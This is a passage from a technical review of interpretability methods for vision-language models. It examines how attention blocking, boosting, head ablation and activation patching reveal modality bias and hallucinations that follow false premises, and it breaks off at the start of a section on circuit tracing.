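The two explanations overlap. Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so rich meaning can reduce the attention an image token gets only through its key or the queries compared with it. It is still unclear whether image keys score low because the language model's matrices were never fitted to images, or because the tokens have already gone through so much processing. Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that testing their account would require retraining a model.

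One could train four versions of the same model with the same data and number of parameters. Two would take their image tokens from the end of the vision encoder and two from a middle layer, where the tokens have been processed less. In each pair, one version would be trained with a penalty on the difference between text and image attention scores. The penalty should apply to the scores rather than the MMD, because training might lower the MMD by moving the keys only in directions that don't affect the scores.

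All four versions would then answer questions in which text and image conflict. The test would use only pictures that every version reads correctly without the conflicting text. If a mismatch in the keys causes the bias, the penalty should reduce it whichever encoder layer supplies the image tokens. If rich meaning is the cause, the less processed tokens should get more attention in the early layers and influence the answer more, even without the penalty.

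## Checking attention plots by blocking attention

An attention plot suggests which tokens a model draws on. Researchers can test this with attention blocking, in which they stop some tokens from attending to others, run the model again and measure how the output changes.

The usual method adds −∞ to the chosen attention scores before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the blocked tokens get no weight, and the softmax divides their share among the rest. If $B$ is the set of blocked tokens, the weight on any other token $j$ becomes

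$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_{i \in B} \alpha_i}$$

In a head that gives 90% of its attention to the image, blocking the image before the softmax multiplies every other weight by ten. The head may then produce a vector unlike any it produced in training, and later layers may fail because of that rather than because the image is missing. Setting the image weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others, is no better, because it leaves the head with only a tenth of its usual total weight.

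In their 2025 study of ten models, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow*, Kim and colleagues used a milder method called mean ablation. They replaced the image's keys and values in a head with averages over 100 photographs and recomputed the attention. The head can still attend to the image positions, but it gets no information about the actual picture. The averages should keep the attention weights closer to their normal range, though they aren't a natural input either.

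### An earlier test on video models

In *Dissecting Multimodality in VideoQA Transformer Models by Impairing Modality Fusion*, Rawal, Matyasko and colleagues (2024) disrupted attention in models that answer questions about videos. They kept each token's total attention to the video or the text the same but spread it evenly. For example, a word that gave 30% of its attention to the video still gave 30%, but divided it equally among the video's moments.

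FrozenBiLM scored 43.6% on the ActivityNet-QA benchmark. When the researchers evened out the attention between video and text in both directions, it scored 32.3%, almost the same as with no video (32.2%). On the NeXT-QA benchmark, neither evening out the attention nor removing the video made any real difference, so the model was answering those questions from the text.

The other model, JustAsk, never lost more than a point when the researchers evened out its attention. They concluded that it had not learned to combine the modalities. But on ActivityNet-QA it lost 10.5 points without the video, so it was using the video. It may have needed only an average over all the frames, which evened-out attention still provides.

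The researchers suspected that existing benchmarks rarely require a model to combine video and text. They built a harder test by asking about the order of events and swapping the events in a second version of each video. FrozenBiLM answered correctly for both versions 54.1% of the time. A related change, which averaged the video tokens themselves, reduced this to 3.6%, so the model did depend on the details of the video for these questions.

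### Attention at each generated word

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, measured how attention shifts as a model writes its answer. They divided the input into chunks, such as the image, the text, the instruction and the words generated so far. If $A_t[\ell,h,j]$ is the weight on token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ while the model generates token $t$, the attention to chunk $c$ is

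$$\alpha_t(c) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in c} A_t[\ell,h,j]$$

Each chunk's attention value is its total share of attention, averaged over all layers and heads. Each value was then centred by subtracting the chunk's mean over all generated tokens and test questions. In one example, the first token of the input, an attention sink, got about 0.3 of the attention throughout, and centring reduced this to about zero. A centred plot therefore shows when a chunk gets more attention than usual, but not how much it usually gets, so it can't reveal a constant preference for text.

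Their main test, Fruit-Math, pairs 938 photographs of 11 kinds of fruit with unrelated arithmetic puzzles. The model has to complete the sentences "The fruit in the image is …" and "The answer to the math puzzle is …". Each answer can come from only one source, either the photograph or the puzzle. Another model, Gemini, labelled the role of each word, which let the researchers average over answers with different wording.

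Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name, and attention to the text peaked at the puzzle's answer. These are the increases over the introductory words just before each answer, in percentage points of total attention:

| Model | Image, at the fruit's name | Text, at the puzzle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 9.5 |
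| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.0 | 7.5 |

When the researchers asked for the puzzle first, the peaks swapped places. Qwen2-7B, a language model without vision, showed the same pattern when it had to answer from two unrelated texts, so multimodal models may inherit this pattern from their language component.

Attention can peak even when the answer is wrong. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B attended to the puzzle at the right moment but solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles. The timing is also slightly imprecise. The model takes each word it has just generated as input for the next one, so attention to the image stays high just after "strawberry" as well.

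### Blocking the image at the fruit's name

Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image at different points in the answer. What they call lazy blocking affects only the position that is generating the next word. Information can still leak to it, because other tokens after the image may have collected visual information in earlier layers. Total blocking prevents every token after the image from attending to it. The accuracies for naming the fruit were:

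| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Lazy, at the name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| Total, at the name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Total, at the words before it | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

The last row is the most important control. It uses the same kind of blocking at more steps, yet accuracy did not fall, so the drop from blocking at the fruit's name isn't just a general effect of blocking. The models needed the image when they named the fruit, as the plots had suggested.

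In the two 7B models, total blocking lowered accuracy by about 18 points more than lazy blocking, which gives a rough idea of how much information leaked through other tokens. In the smallest model, lazy blocking lowered accuracy far more than total blocking did, although it leaves more information available. Under lazy blocking, this model more often denied that there was a fruit or named something from the puzzle. Accuracy under blocking therefore depends partly on how a model reacts to an abnormal state.

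The wrong answers under total blocking differed between models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B relied on a language prior and answered "banana" for about 62% of the pictures, including 104 of the strawberries. Its accuracy was 15.0%, below the 19% it would have scored by always answering "strawberry", the most common fruit in the set. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B often answered with a noun from the puzzle, as in "The fruit in the image is cookies." Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave answers such as "not applicable" in about 44% of cases.

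Qwen2.5-VL-3B sometimes recovered partway through a sentence, as in "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges". It was able to recover because the blocking lasted only one step. The published accuracy for this model is 37.3% in the main results but about 55% in a breakdown by fruit. The two figures may differ because these recoveries were scored differently.

The "banana" answers show that losing access to the image at one word is enough to produce something that looks like modality bias, but not that ordinary biased answers arise this way. Showing that would require evidence that attention to the image is unusually low when a model gives a biased answer, and that raising it corrects the answer.

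Blocking attention also confirmed that the instruction was important. Attention to it rose when the models moved from the fruit to the puzzle. Blocking that attention at that point cut the share of responses with any answer to the puzzle from 83.9% to 0.2% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 84.2% to 1.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but accuracy on the fruit did not fall. Blocking attention to the first input token throughout did no harm, although that token received a large share of attention.

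### Boosting the image or the text

Gupta and colleagues tested the opposite intervention on a modality conflict. The caption might place a cake above a banana when the picture shows it below, and the model has to report both relations. They multiplied the weights on one chunk by $\beta$ and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. A chunk with share $\alpha$ then gets

$$\alpha' = \frac{\beta\alpha}{1 - \alpha + \beta\alpha}$$

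In one version they boosted the image at every generated word. In the other, they boosted the image only where the model began to state the relation in the picture, and the caption only where it began to state the relation in the caption. Each cell gives the accuracy for the picture, then for the caption:

| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Relevant source boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
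| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 24.3%, 54.1% | 15.1%, 12.9% | 52.9%, 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.3%, 63.9% | 31.8%, 30.0% | 39.6%, 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7%, 81.4% | 29.0%, 30.7% | 59.3%, 87.6% |

The targeted boost raised the share of responses with both relations right from 21.3% to 49.8% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 28.5% to 37.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 50.7% to 53.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attention plots had suggested that LLaVA-OneVision-7B would gain the most. Its attention to the image did not peak when it described the picture, and it attended to the caption instead, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image already peaked at that point.

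This is some of the better evidence that poorly timed attention contributes to a modality bias, but the boost was extreme. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the image had 7.6% of the attention, and by the formula a $\beta$ of 50 raises that to about 80%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a $\beta$ of 200 would raise it from 7.2% to about 94%. These estimates use average shares, but they suggest that the boost came close to blocking attention to everything else. Alzahrani and colleagues multiplied the weights by two or three when they boosted the altered parts of their pictures, and gained only 3.3 points.

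LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on the caption also rose by 30 points. If its only problem had been relying too much on text, it should have reported the caption well from the start, so it may instead have had trouble keeping the two descriptions apart. Boosting the wrong source at the same words would be a useful control. The method also requires knowing in advance which word depends on which source, which was possible here because the researchers had specified the answer's format.

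### Other routes from the image to the answer

A large drop in accuracy after blocking is easier to interpret than no drop. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared blocking with activation patching in Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the model on two pictures with the same question and copied the question tokens' vectors from one run into the other at every layer. If the answer changed to fit the other picture, the model must normally read the visual information from the question tokens. If it did not, the model must read it more directly from the image. The results for photographs were:

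| Task | Answers that followed the copied question tokens | Accuracy change, last token blocked from image | Accuracy change, question tokens blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Position of one object relative to another | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of an object in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

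When naming objects, the model normally read from the image directly, yet stopping the last token from attending to the image did not lower accuracy. The question tokens also contained enough information to name the object. In a separate test, Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise but kept the question tokens' vectors from the original run, and the model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly. It could therefore switch to a route it doesn't normally use. The researchers point out that blocking a route shows what a model can do without it, not whether the model normally uses it.

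Image information may also have reached the answer indirectly through tokens outside the question. Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and Kim and colleagues found that such tokens matter. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues kept only the most important heads and let image information reach only the final colon and parts of the word "ASSISTANT" before it. The answer kept 97.7% of the score it had with the same heads and no such restriction. Blocking only the colon would still have let image information through "ASSISTANT".

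The order of the prompt also matters, because a question that comes before the image cannot attend to it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) blocked the answer position from attending to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the question came first and did not change when it came last. Blocking a random stretch of text of equal size changed accuracy by less than a point in either case.

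This may partly explain why lazy blocking did so much damage to the Qwen models in Fruit-Math, where the question also came first. It can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B got the image first and still lost 31.5 points.

In longer answers, a model can rely on its own words instead of the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour. When it answered immediately, blocking the generated tokens from attending to the image had no effect. When it reasoned in writing first, blocking lowered accuracy, but the loss was small if the blocking began only after 64 tokens. A text description removed the loss only if it included the colours. Declining attention to the image late in an answer may therefore mean that the model has already written down what it needs.

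### Removing many attention heads at once

Gupta and colleagues blocked all heads together. To find out which heads matter, Kim and colleagues first applied mean ablation to one head at a time. The task was to name the main object in 200 photographs, chosen because the model had named that object correctly. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score.

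The effects may be this small either because many heads each contribute a little, or because several heads supply the same information and the others compensate when one is removed. If either of two heads is enough for a correct answer, removing them one at a time has no effect, so both appear useless even though removing both together makes the model fail.

Kim and colleagues therefore used head attribution. For each photograph, they ablated a random 75% of the heads, recorded the score, and repeated this 10,000 times with different selections. The score is scaled to be 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact. They then fitted a linear regression:

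$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_{n} \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and $\theta_n$ is the head's estimated contribution. In the two-head example, if each head is intact a quarter of the time, the other is ablated in three quarters of the runs. The regression therefore gives each head a contribution of 0.75 instead of 0.

The regression explained between 77% and 92% of the variation in the score ($R^2$) on ablations it had not been fitted to, depending on the model. The fit is good, but the regression describes a model with three quarters of its heads missing. It is also linear and has no terms for interactions between heads, so it can't represent compensation.

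Their other test does provide evidence of compensation. They ranked the heads by $\theta_n$ and counted how many of the top heads they had to keep, with all others ablated, for the score to exceed 0.8. Then they counted how many of the top heads they had to remove from the intact model for the score to fall below 0.2. The second number was considerably larger, and the difference grew with model size. If the heads' effects simply added up, the two numbers would be equal, because removing heads that contribute 0.8 would leave 0.2. Other heads must therefore have been making up for the missing ones.

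*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* by Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) reports that a small number of individual heads in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 had large effects. Both studies can be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because this one restored heads instead of removing them. The researchers erased an object from a picture, then copied one head's output from a run on the original picture into the run on the edited one. In the example with two heads, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one to a model that lacks both brings back the correct answer.

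The earlier finding that a head's attention to the image doesn't correlate with its contribution also relies on these estimates. In the LLaVA models, for instance, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. However, the researchers averaged each head's attention over all of the roughly 20 text tokens, although only the last few received much of the information that mattered. A head that attended to the image only from the final colon would have a low average, so comparing only the relevant tokens might have shown a stronger correlation.

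A comparison between image tokens instead of heads also supports this. Kim and colleagues weighted the heads and text tokens by their measured importance, and found a correlation of 0.70 between an image token's attention weight and its contribution in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention was a fairly good guide to which parts of the image mattered once they knew which heads and text tokens to look at.

### Reading modality bias from an attention plot

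The results on total attention and on single heads are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Roughly, head $h$ contributes $c_h a_h(t)$ at word $t$, where $a_h(t)$ is its attention to the image and $c_h$ is the effect per unit of attention. Different heads at one word can differ in both attention and $c_h$, which may be zero for many heads, whereas each $c_h$ stays roughly constant when we compare the same heads at two words.

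Suppose one head always gives the image 80% of its attention but contributes nothing. A second head supplies all the visual information, and its attention to the image is 5% before the fruit's name and 45% at the name. The average across the two heads rises from 42.5% to 62.5%, so a plot over time correctly shows when the model uses the image. But ranking the heads by their attention at the fruit's name puts the useless head first. The plot over time would also mislead if the useless head's attention rose and fell, so a peak still needs to be checked by blocking attention.

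Comparing the image's share of attention over time, or between biased and unbiased answers from the same model, is therefore more informative than looking at the size of the share. When the picture and caption conflicted, the image's recorded share was almost the same in LLaVA-OneVision-7B (7.6%) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7.2%), but Qwen was more than twice as accurate about the picture. A plot of the average shares would not have shown the difference in timing.

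More attention to the image can accompany worse answers. Boosting the image throughout made both 7B models less accurate about the picture. Abhinandan and colleagues examined 150 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got right when the question came after the image but wrong when it came before. When the question came first, the model hardly attended to it, and the answer position's attention to the image peaked at 24%, compared with 9% when the question came last.

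Low attention from the last token to the image is also weak evidence of text dominance, especially for spatial questions. In *Instruction Anchor* (2026), blocking the routes into the instruction's tokens had a much larger effect than blocking the direct routes to the answer.

If blocking leaves a biased answer unchanged, the model may not have used the picture, or the information may have reached the answer by another route. Blocking every route at every layer would rule out another route, but it would have the same effect as withholding the picture, which can be done without access to the model's internals. Blocking provides more information than a blank-image test only when it is limited to certain words, layers, tokens or heads and compared with an equally large disruption elsewhere.

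## Finding the attention heads that follow false text

Blocking attention shows which tokens an answer needs, but a head can attend to the right tokens and still push the answer the wrong way. To find such heads, researchers replace a head's output and see how the answer changes. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions that presuppose an object the picture lacks. It reports that some heads push a model towards the false premise and others push it away.

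### Copying an activation from one run into another

Their method is a form of activation patching, where activations are the vectors that a model's components produce. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" shifts the answer towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. If the answer doesn't shift, the information was elsewhere, or other components compensated for the change. The technique is also called resample ablation or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

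A patched head can affect the answer directly or through later heads that use its output. Activation patching measures the two effects together, while path patching separates them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes path patching in the language model GPT-2 small. The researchers patch one head, hold all the other attention heads at their original values, and record what a chosen receiving component would compute. They then run the model again with only the receiver changed, set to the recorded value. If the receiver is the final vector, from which the model produces its answer, the result is the head's direct effect.

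Jiang and colleagues call their method path patching, but they describe replacing a head's whole output and don't mention holding other heads fixed. Their scores therefore seem to combine direct and indirect effects.

### Scoring a head

The questions come from MMMC, a benchmark of conflicts between questions and pictures. In the conflict run, the model gets a picture and a question with a false premise. In the clean run, it gets the same picture with a matching question that lacks the false premise. The researchers measure how strongly the model favours the false answer over the true one, where each answer is a single token naming an object:

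$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

They then repeat the conflict run with the output of one head replaced by its value from the clean run. The head's score is the resulting drop in $\mathcal{L}$, averaged over 256 examples:

$$I = \mathrm{mean}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{conflict}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}}\big]$$

Here is an invented example. The picture shows a child with a kite, and the question assumes that the child has a balloon.

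| Run | p("balloon") | p("kite") | $\mathcal{L}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | |
| Conflict, head A patched | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Conflict, head B patched | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.79 | −0.69 |

Patching head A makes the false answer less likely, so A's original output was supporting that answer. Jiang and colleagues call heads like A driving heads. Head B is a resisting head, because patching it makes the false answer more likely.

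The researchers scored every head in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Driving and resisting heads were both mostly in the middle and later layers. On average, the driving heads' scores added up to 1.51 times the resisting heads' total. The resisting effect was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2% of it, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving effect. They conclude that a widespread push towards the premise outweighs resistance from a few heads.

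The ratio of 1.51 is largely another way of stating that the false premise misled the models. If the heads' effects added up exactly, the sum of all the scores would equal the amount by which the premise raises $\mathcal{L}$. The premise misleads a model by raising $\mathcal{L}$, so the positive scores would have to outweigh the negative ones. Real effects don't add up exactly, so this argument is only approximate.

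The difference in concentration is the more informative result because it doesn't follow from the models' behaviour in this way. Combining the averages suggests that the five strongest resisting heads have about 30% more combined weight than the five strongest driving heads.

### Removing the driving heads

Jiang and colleagues also set the outputs of groups of heads to zero while the models answered 500 other questions, because patching one head at a time doesn't show what happens when a model writes a whole answer. Removing the driving heads made all five models follow the false premise less often, and removing the resisting heads made them follow it more often. Removing equal numbers of both gave rates in between, often close to or above the original rate. Removing random heads, in the same number as the driving heads, barely changed the rate.

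The researchers had identified the driving heads from questions about missing objects, but removing them also helped with false attributes and relations, and on a separate benchmark, SCI-SemanticConflict. These are the percentages of answers that followed the false premise, before and after removal:

| Model | Object | Attribute | Relation | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83 → 22.50 | 55.35 → 48.43 | 56.87 → 47.44 | 64.00 → 48.60 |
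| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51 → 25.93 | 55.66 → 44.34 | 58.76 → 55.52 | 44.60 → 39.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39 → 22.43 | 65.41 → 33.02 | 67.65 → 47.71 | 94.80 → 76.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.03 → 42.87 | 84.91 → 59.12 | 80.32 → 62.26 | 94.00 → 75.60 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35 → 66.13 | 94.34 → 77.36 | 92.45 → 79.51 | 99.20 → 95.00 |

This is good evidence that the heads affect how often a model follows a false premise in general. But they account for only part of the problem, since more than three quarters of the object errors remained in Qwen2.5-VL.

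The random control could be stronger. It drew heads from the whole model, although the driving heads are concentrated in the middle and later layers, and it averaged only five draws. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* recommends many random sets drawn from the same layers as the heads under test. Redirecting the attention of such sets in Qwen3-VL-8B gave scores from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing against a single random set could make almost any result look exceptional. But stopping the sets from attending to the image had an average effect close to zero. Setting heads to zero is more like stopping them from attending to the image than redirecting their attention, so a better control would probably not overturn the result of Jiang and colleagues.

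### Removing heads only when there is a conflict

Driving heads may also help the model answer ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore built MACI, which removes them only when it detects a conflict. It averages the resisting heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt and passes the average to a simple classifier trained to recognise false premises. If the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, MACI sets the driving heads to zero.

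The classifier distinguished conflicting from clean questions with an AUROC of 0.89–0.95. A classifier that used the driving heads did about as well. Both groups therefore contain information about the conflict, and the labels "driving" and "resisting" describe only their effects on the answer. The results for object conflicts were:

| Model | Followed the false premise | Correct on clean questions |
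|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83% → 24.10% | 78.18% → 77.73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51% → 26.39% | 74.68% → 74.60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39% → 26.24% | 71.85% → 69.95% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.03% → 46.83% | 73.46% → 68.80% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35% → 67.58% | 63.39% → 56.90% |

Scores on clean questions fell only slightly in the two Qwen models, but by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. False alarms could explain the larger drops, or the driving heads in those two models may matter more for ordinary questions.

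An answer that doesn't follow the false premise can still be wrong. A judge model rated the overall quality of the answers from 0 to 4, and MACI did not raise the average rating for any model. The average fell slightly for four models and stayed at 2.94 for Qwen3-VL. MACI may therefore have replaced some false answers with others that were no better.

### What the two runs have in common

Because the conflict and clean runs use the same picture, patching can only detect heads whose output depends on the wording of the question. A head that fails to pass on what the picture shows, whatever the question, has the same output in both runs. It therefore scores zero, even though it may be one reason the model overlooks the picture. Driving heads respond to a premise but do not necessarily ignore the image.

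The scores also don't show what a driving head computes. It might copy the object's name from the question, or it might suppress a correction the model would otherwise make. Jiang and colleagues say they assume nothing about the signal in each head when they label it. None of their experiments tests why training produced these heads.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared runs that had the same question but different pictures, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Patching the text tokens alone changed at most 2% of answers in nine models. Patching the image tokens alone produced 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL and nearly all of it in the LLaVA models. Because the text was identical in both runs, the text tokens could differ only in information that came from the picture. This limits the paper's inference that text tokens provide no causal information about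 whether the model follows the picture. The experiment couldn't have detected heads that respond to a false premise.

### When the picture wins by default

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also looked for the heads that determine which source a model follows, but in its blue strawberry experiment the picture contradicted the model's own knowledge. All five models usually gave the colour in the picture when asked for it. When asked what colour the object usually is, they were right 92–96% of the time with an ordinary picture, but often gave the picture's colour when the object had an unusual one.

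The researchers patched activations at the last token, in both directions, between runs with the same recoloured picture but different questions, one about the object in the picture and one about its usual colour. When they copied the whole vector, information that produced the picture's colour was available 3 to 19 layers before information that produced the usual colour. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads clearly affected the choice between the two colours, and most of these were in the second half of the model.

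They then zeroed the outputs of the heads that promoted the choice. They tested this on only the 73 to 212 pictures, out of 467, for which a model had answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Usual colour correct, recoloured picture | Usual-colour answers changed by removal | Picture-colour answers changed by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
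| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The researchers conclude that models follow the picture by default and need particular heads to override it with prior knowledge. These heads are not specific to colour, since a second search using odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, found most of them again, including all 12 in PaliGemma 2 10B.

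This is compatible with the results of Jiang and colleagues, because a model may follow a picture over its memory and still follow a user's claim over the picture. The heads also have different roles in the two tests. Here they help the model answer correctly, so removing them would be harmful.

However, the evidence for a visual default depends partly on the choice of runs. The runs in the main test differed only in the question, so the search again favoured heads that respond to wording. The researchers repeated the search with the same question and different pictures, then removed the heads they found. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this changed 40.6% of the picture-colour answers and only 1.4% of the usual-colour answers, the reverse of the main result. In LLaVA-NeXT, the figures were 32.1% and 3.8%. In the PaliGemma models, more of the usual-colour answers still changed. The paper emphasises that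 40.6% is well below the 68–96% in the main test, but in some models the picture-colour answers clearly depend on particular heads too. The researchers suggest varying the question and the picture in the same experiment to separate these effects.

An attention plot can also miss how the identified heads work. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, these heads gave 19–24 percentage points more of their attention to the image when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, they gave the image 50–90% of their attention with either question, and the average difference between the questions was close to zero. The PaliGemma heads' outputs changed because the vectors they attended to had changed.

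A head can affect the answer while barely attending to the image. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that patching a head in layer 20 of InternVL3 changed 13 of 50 answers. The head gave 96.0% of its attention to its own position and 0.3% to image tokens.

### Whether the same kind of head recurs

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to repeating Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Its prompts gave a false number, such as asking the model to describe four waterlilies when the picture showed three. The researchers removed one head at a time by replacing its output with an average, then chose the 3 to 10 heads per model whose removal most often restored the true count.

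| Model | Followed the false number | Same, random heads removed | Same, chosen heads removed | True count, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

These results are stronger than those for driving heads. The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones, and correct answers became more common as false ones disappeared. Removing the same heads also made the models follow false colours less often. In LLaVA-OneVision, the rate fell from 99.0% to 4.8%.

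But these heads are in a different place. In LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, at least half of the top ten are in the first layer. A head that early may only help to represent the number in the question, in which case removing it would leave later heads with nothing to copy. The early heads and the driving heads could then be parts of the same route. Path patching from one group to the other in the same model would test this.

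Five of the top ten heads are the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which use the same language model with different vision encoders. Each model has several hundred heads, so even one match would rarely happen by chance. The heads therefore probably come from the language model rather than from how each model handles images.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found a greater variety of heads. They paired pictures with false captions, asked Qwen2.5-VL about one or the other, and multiplied a single head's output by factors between −10 and 10. Amplifying some heads made the model more likely to answer from the caption, whichever source the question was about, and amplifying others did the same for the picture. Amplifying what they call router heads made it more likely to answer from the source it was asked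 about. A head that always promotes the caption resembles a driving head, but a router head does not, because it helps the model follow the instruction.

The three heads that Hua and colleagues tested on further datasets are not among the 29 that *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* lists for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Three heads are too few to rule out an overlap between the two studies' findings, but studies that describe their heads in similar terms may not have found the same ones.

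Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, looked for conflict inside each head. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it splits exactly into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens:

$$O = O_{\text{image}} + O_{\text{text}}$$

The effect of the image part or the text part is the change in the answer's score when only that part is removed. To save time, the researchers estimate both effects from gradients. If the image part lowers the next word's score and the text part raises it, the text may be overriding the image. The method then weakens the text part in the heads where text has the largest share of the total effect.

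This approach needs no false premise or second run, so it can find conflicts that Jiang and colleagues' method would miss. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE rose from 81.4% to 87.7%, and the share of its captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 52.8% to 34.2%.

The gains are weaker evidence for the explanation, though. The method also weakens the text part in heads with the opposite conflict, where the text opposes the next word and the image supports it. Treating only these heads gave 87.3% on POPE, and treating only the heads where the text supports the next word and the image opposes it gave 87.5%. If text overriding the image were the main cause of the errors, treating the opposite conflict should have helped much less. The text part can also contain information that text tokens collected from the image in earlier layers.

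Because the method selects heads separately for each word, it doesn't produce a fixed list to compare with the driving heads. It worked best in layers 8–19 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 10–24 for Qwen-VL-Chat. These ranges overlap with the middle and later layers where Jiang and colleagues found most of their heads, but the overlap isn't evidence that the heads are the same.

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill a gap in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They also asked yes-or-no questions about what the model had recognised. When Gemma 3 4B chose a wrong word without the picture and kept it after seeing the picture, it still recognised the correct activity or object 92.9% of the time. But it rejected false statements, such as that the women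 were playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time. The study did not examine attention heads, so its results can't show whether the same heads recur.

Fang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to exclude misleading visual cues. However, a tendency to say "yes" would produce the same pattern, because the correct answer was "yes" to every question about what was present and "no" to every false statement. When models passed all these checks, showing that they understood the picture, language seldom overrode it on this task. They completed the caption correctly in at least 89.9% of these cases, even when the wrong word was far more likely from the text alone.

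The researchers also reworded captions without changing their meaning. When "holding up to her" became "holding in front of her", Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer from "nose" to the correct "face". Such pairs would suit activation patching because only the wording changes and neither caption contains a false claim. Any head that patching identified would be responding to how strongly the wording suggests the wrong answer.

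## Drawing circuit graphs from image patches to words

Removing a head can show that an answer depended on it, but not what information the head carried or what the rest of the model did with it. Circuit tracing is meant to show the whole route as a graph, from the input tokens through intermediate concepts to the next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the current form of the method for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and two groups applied it to an MLLM in 2026. In principle, such a graph could expose modality bias directly, because a word the model took from the text should have only a weak path from the image.

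### A more readable substitute for the MLP

Besides attention, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. An MLP is hard to interpret because its individual units often respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input with only a few units active at a time:

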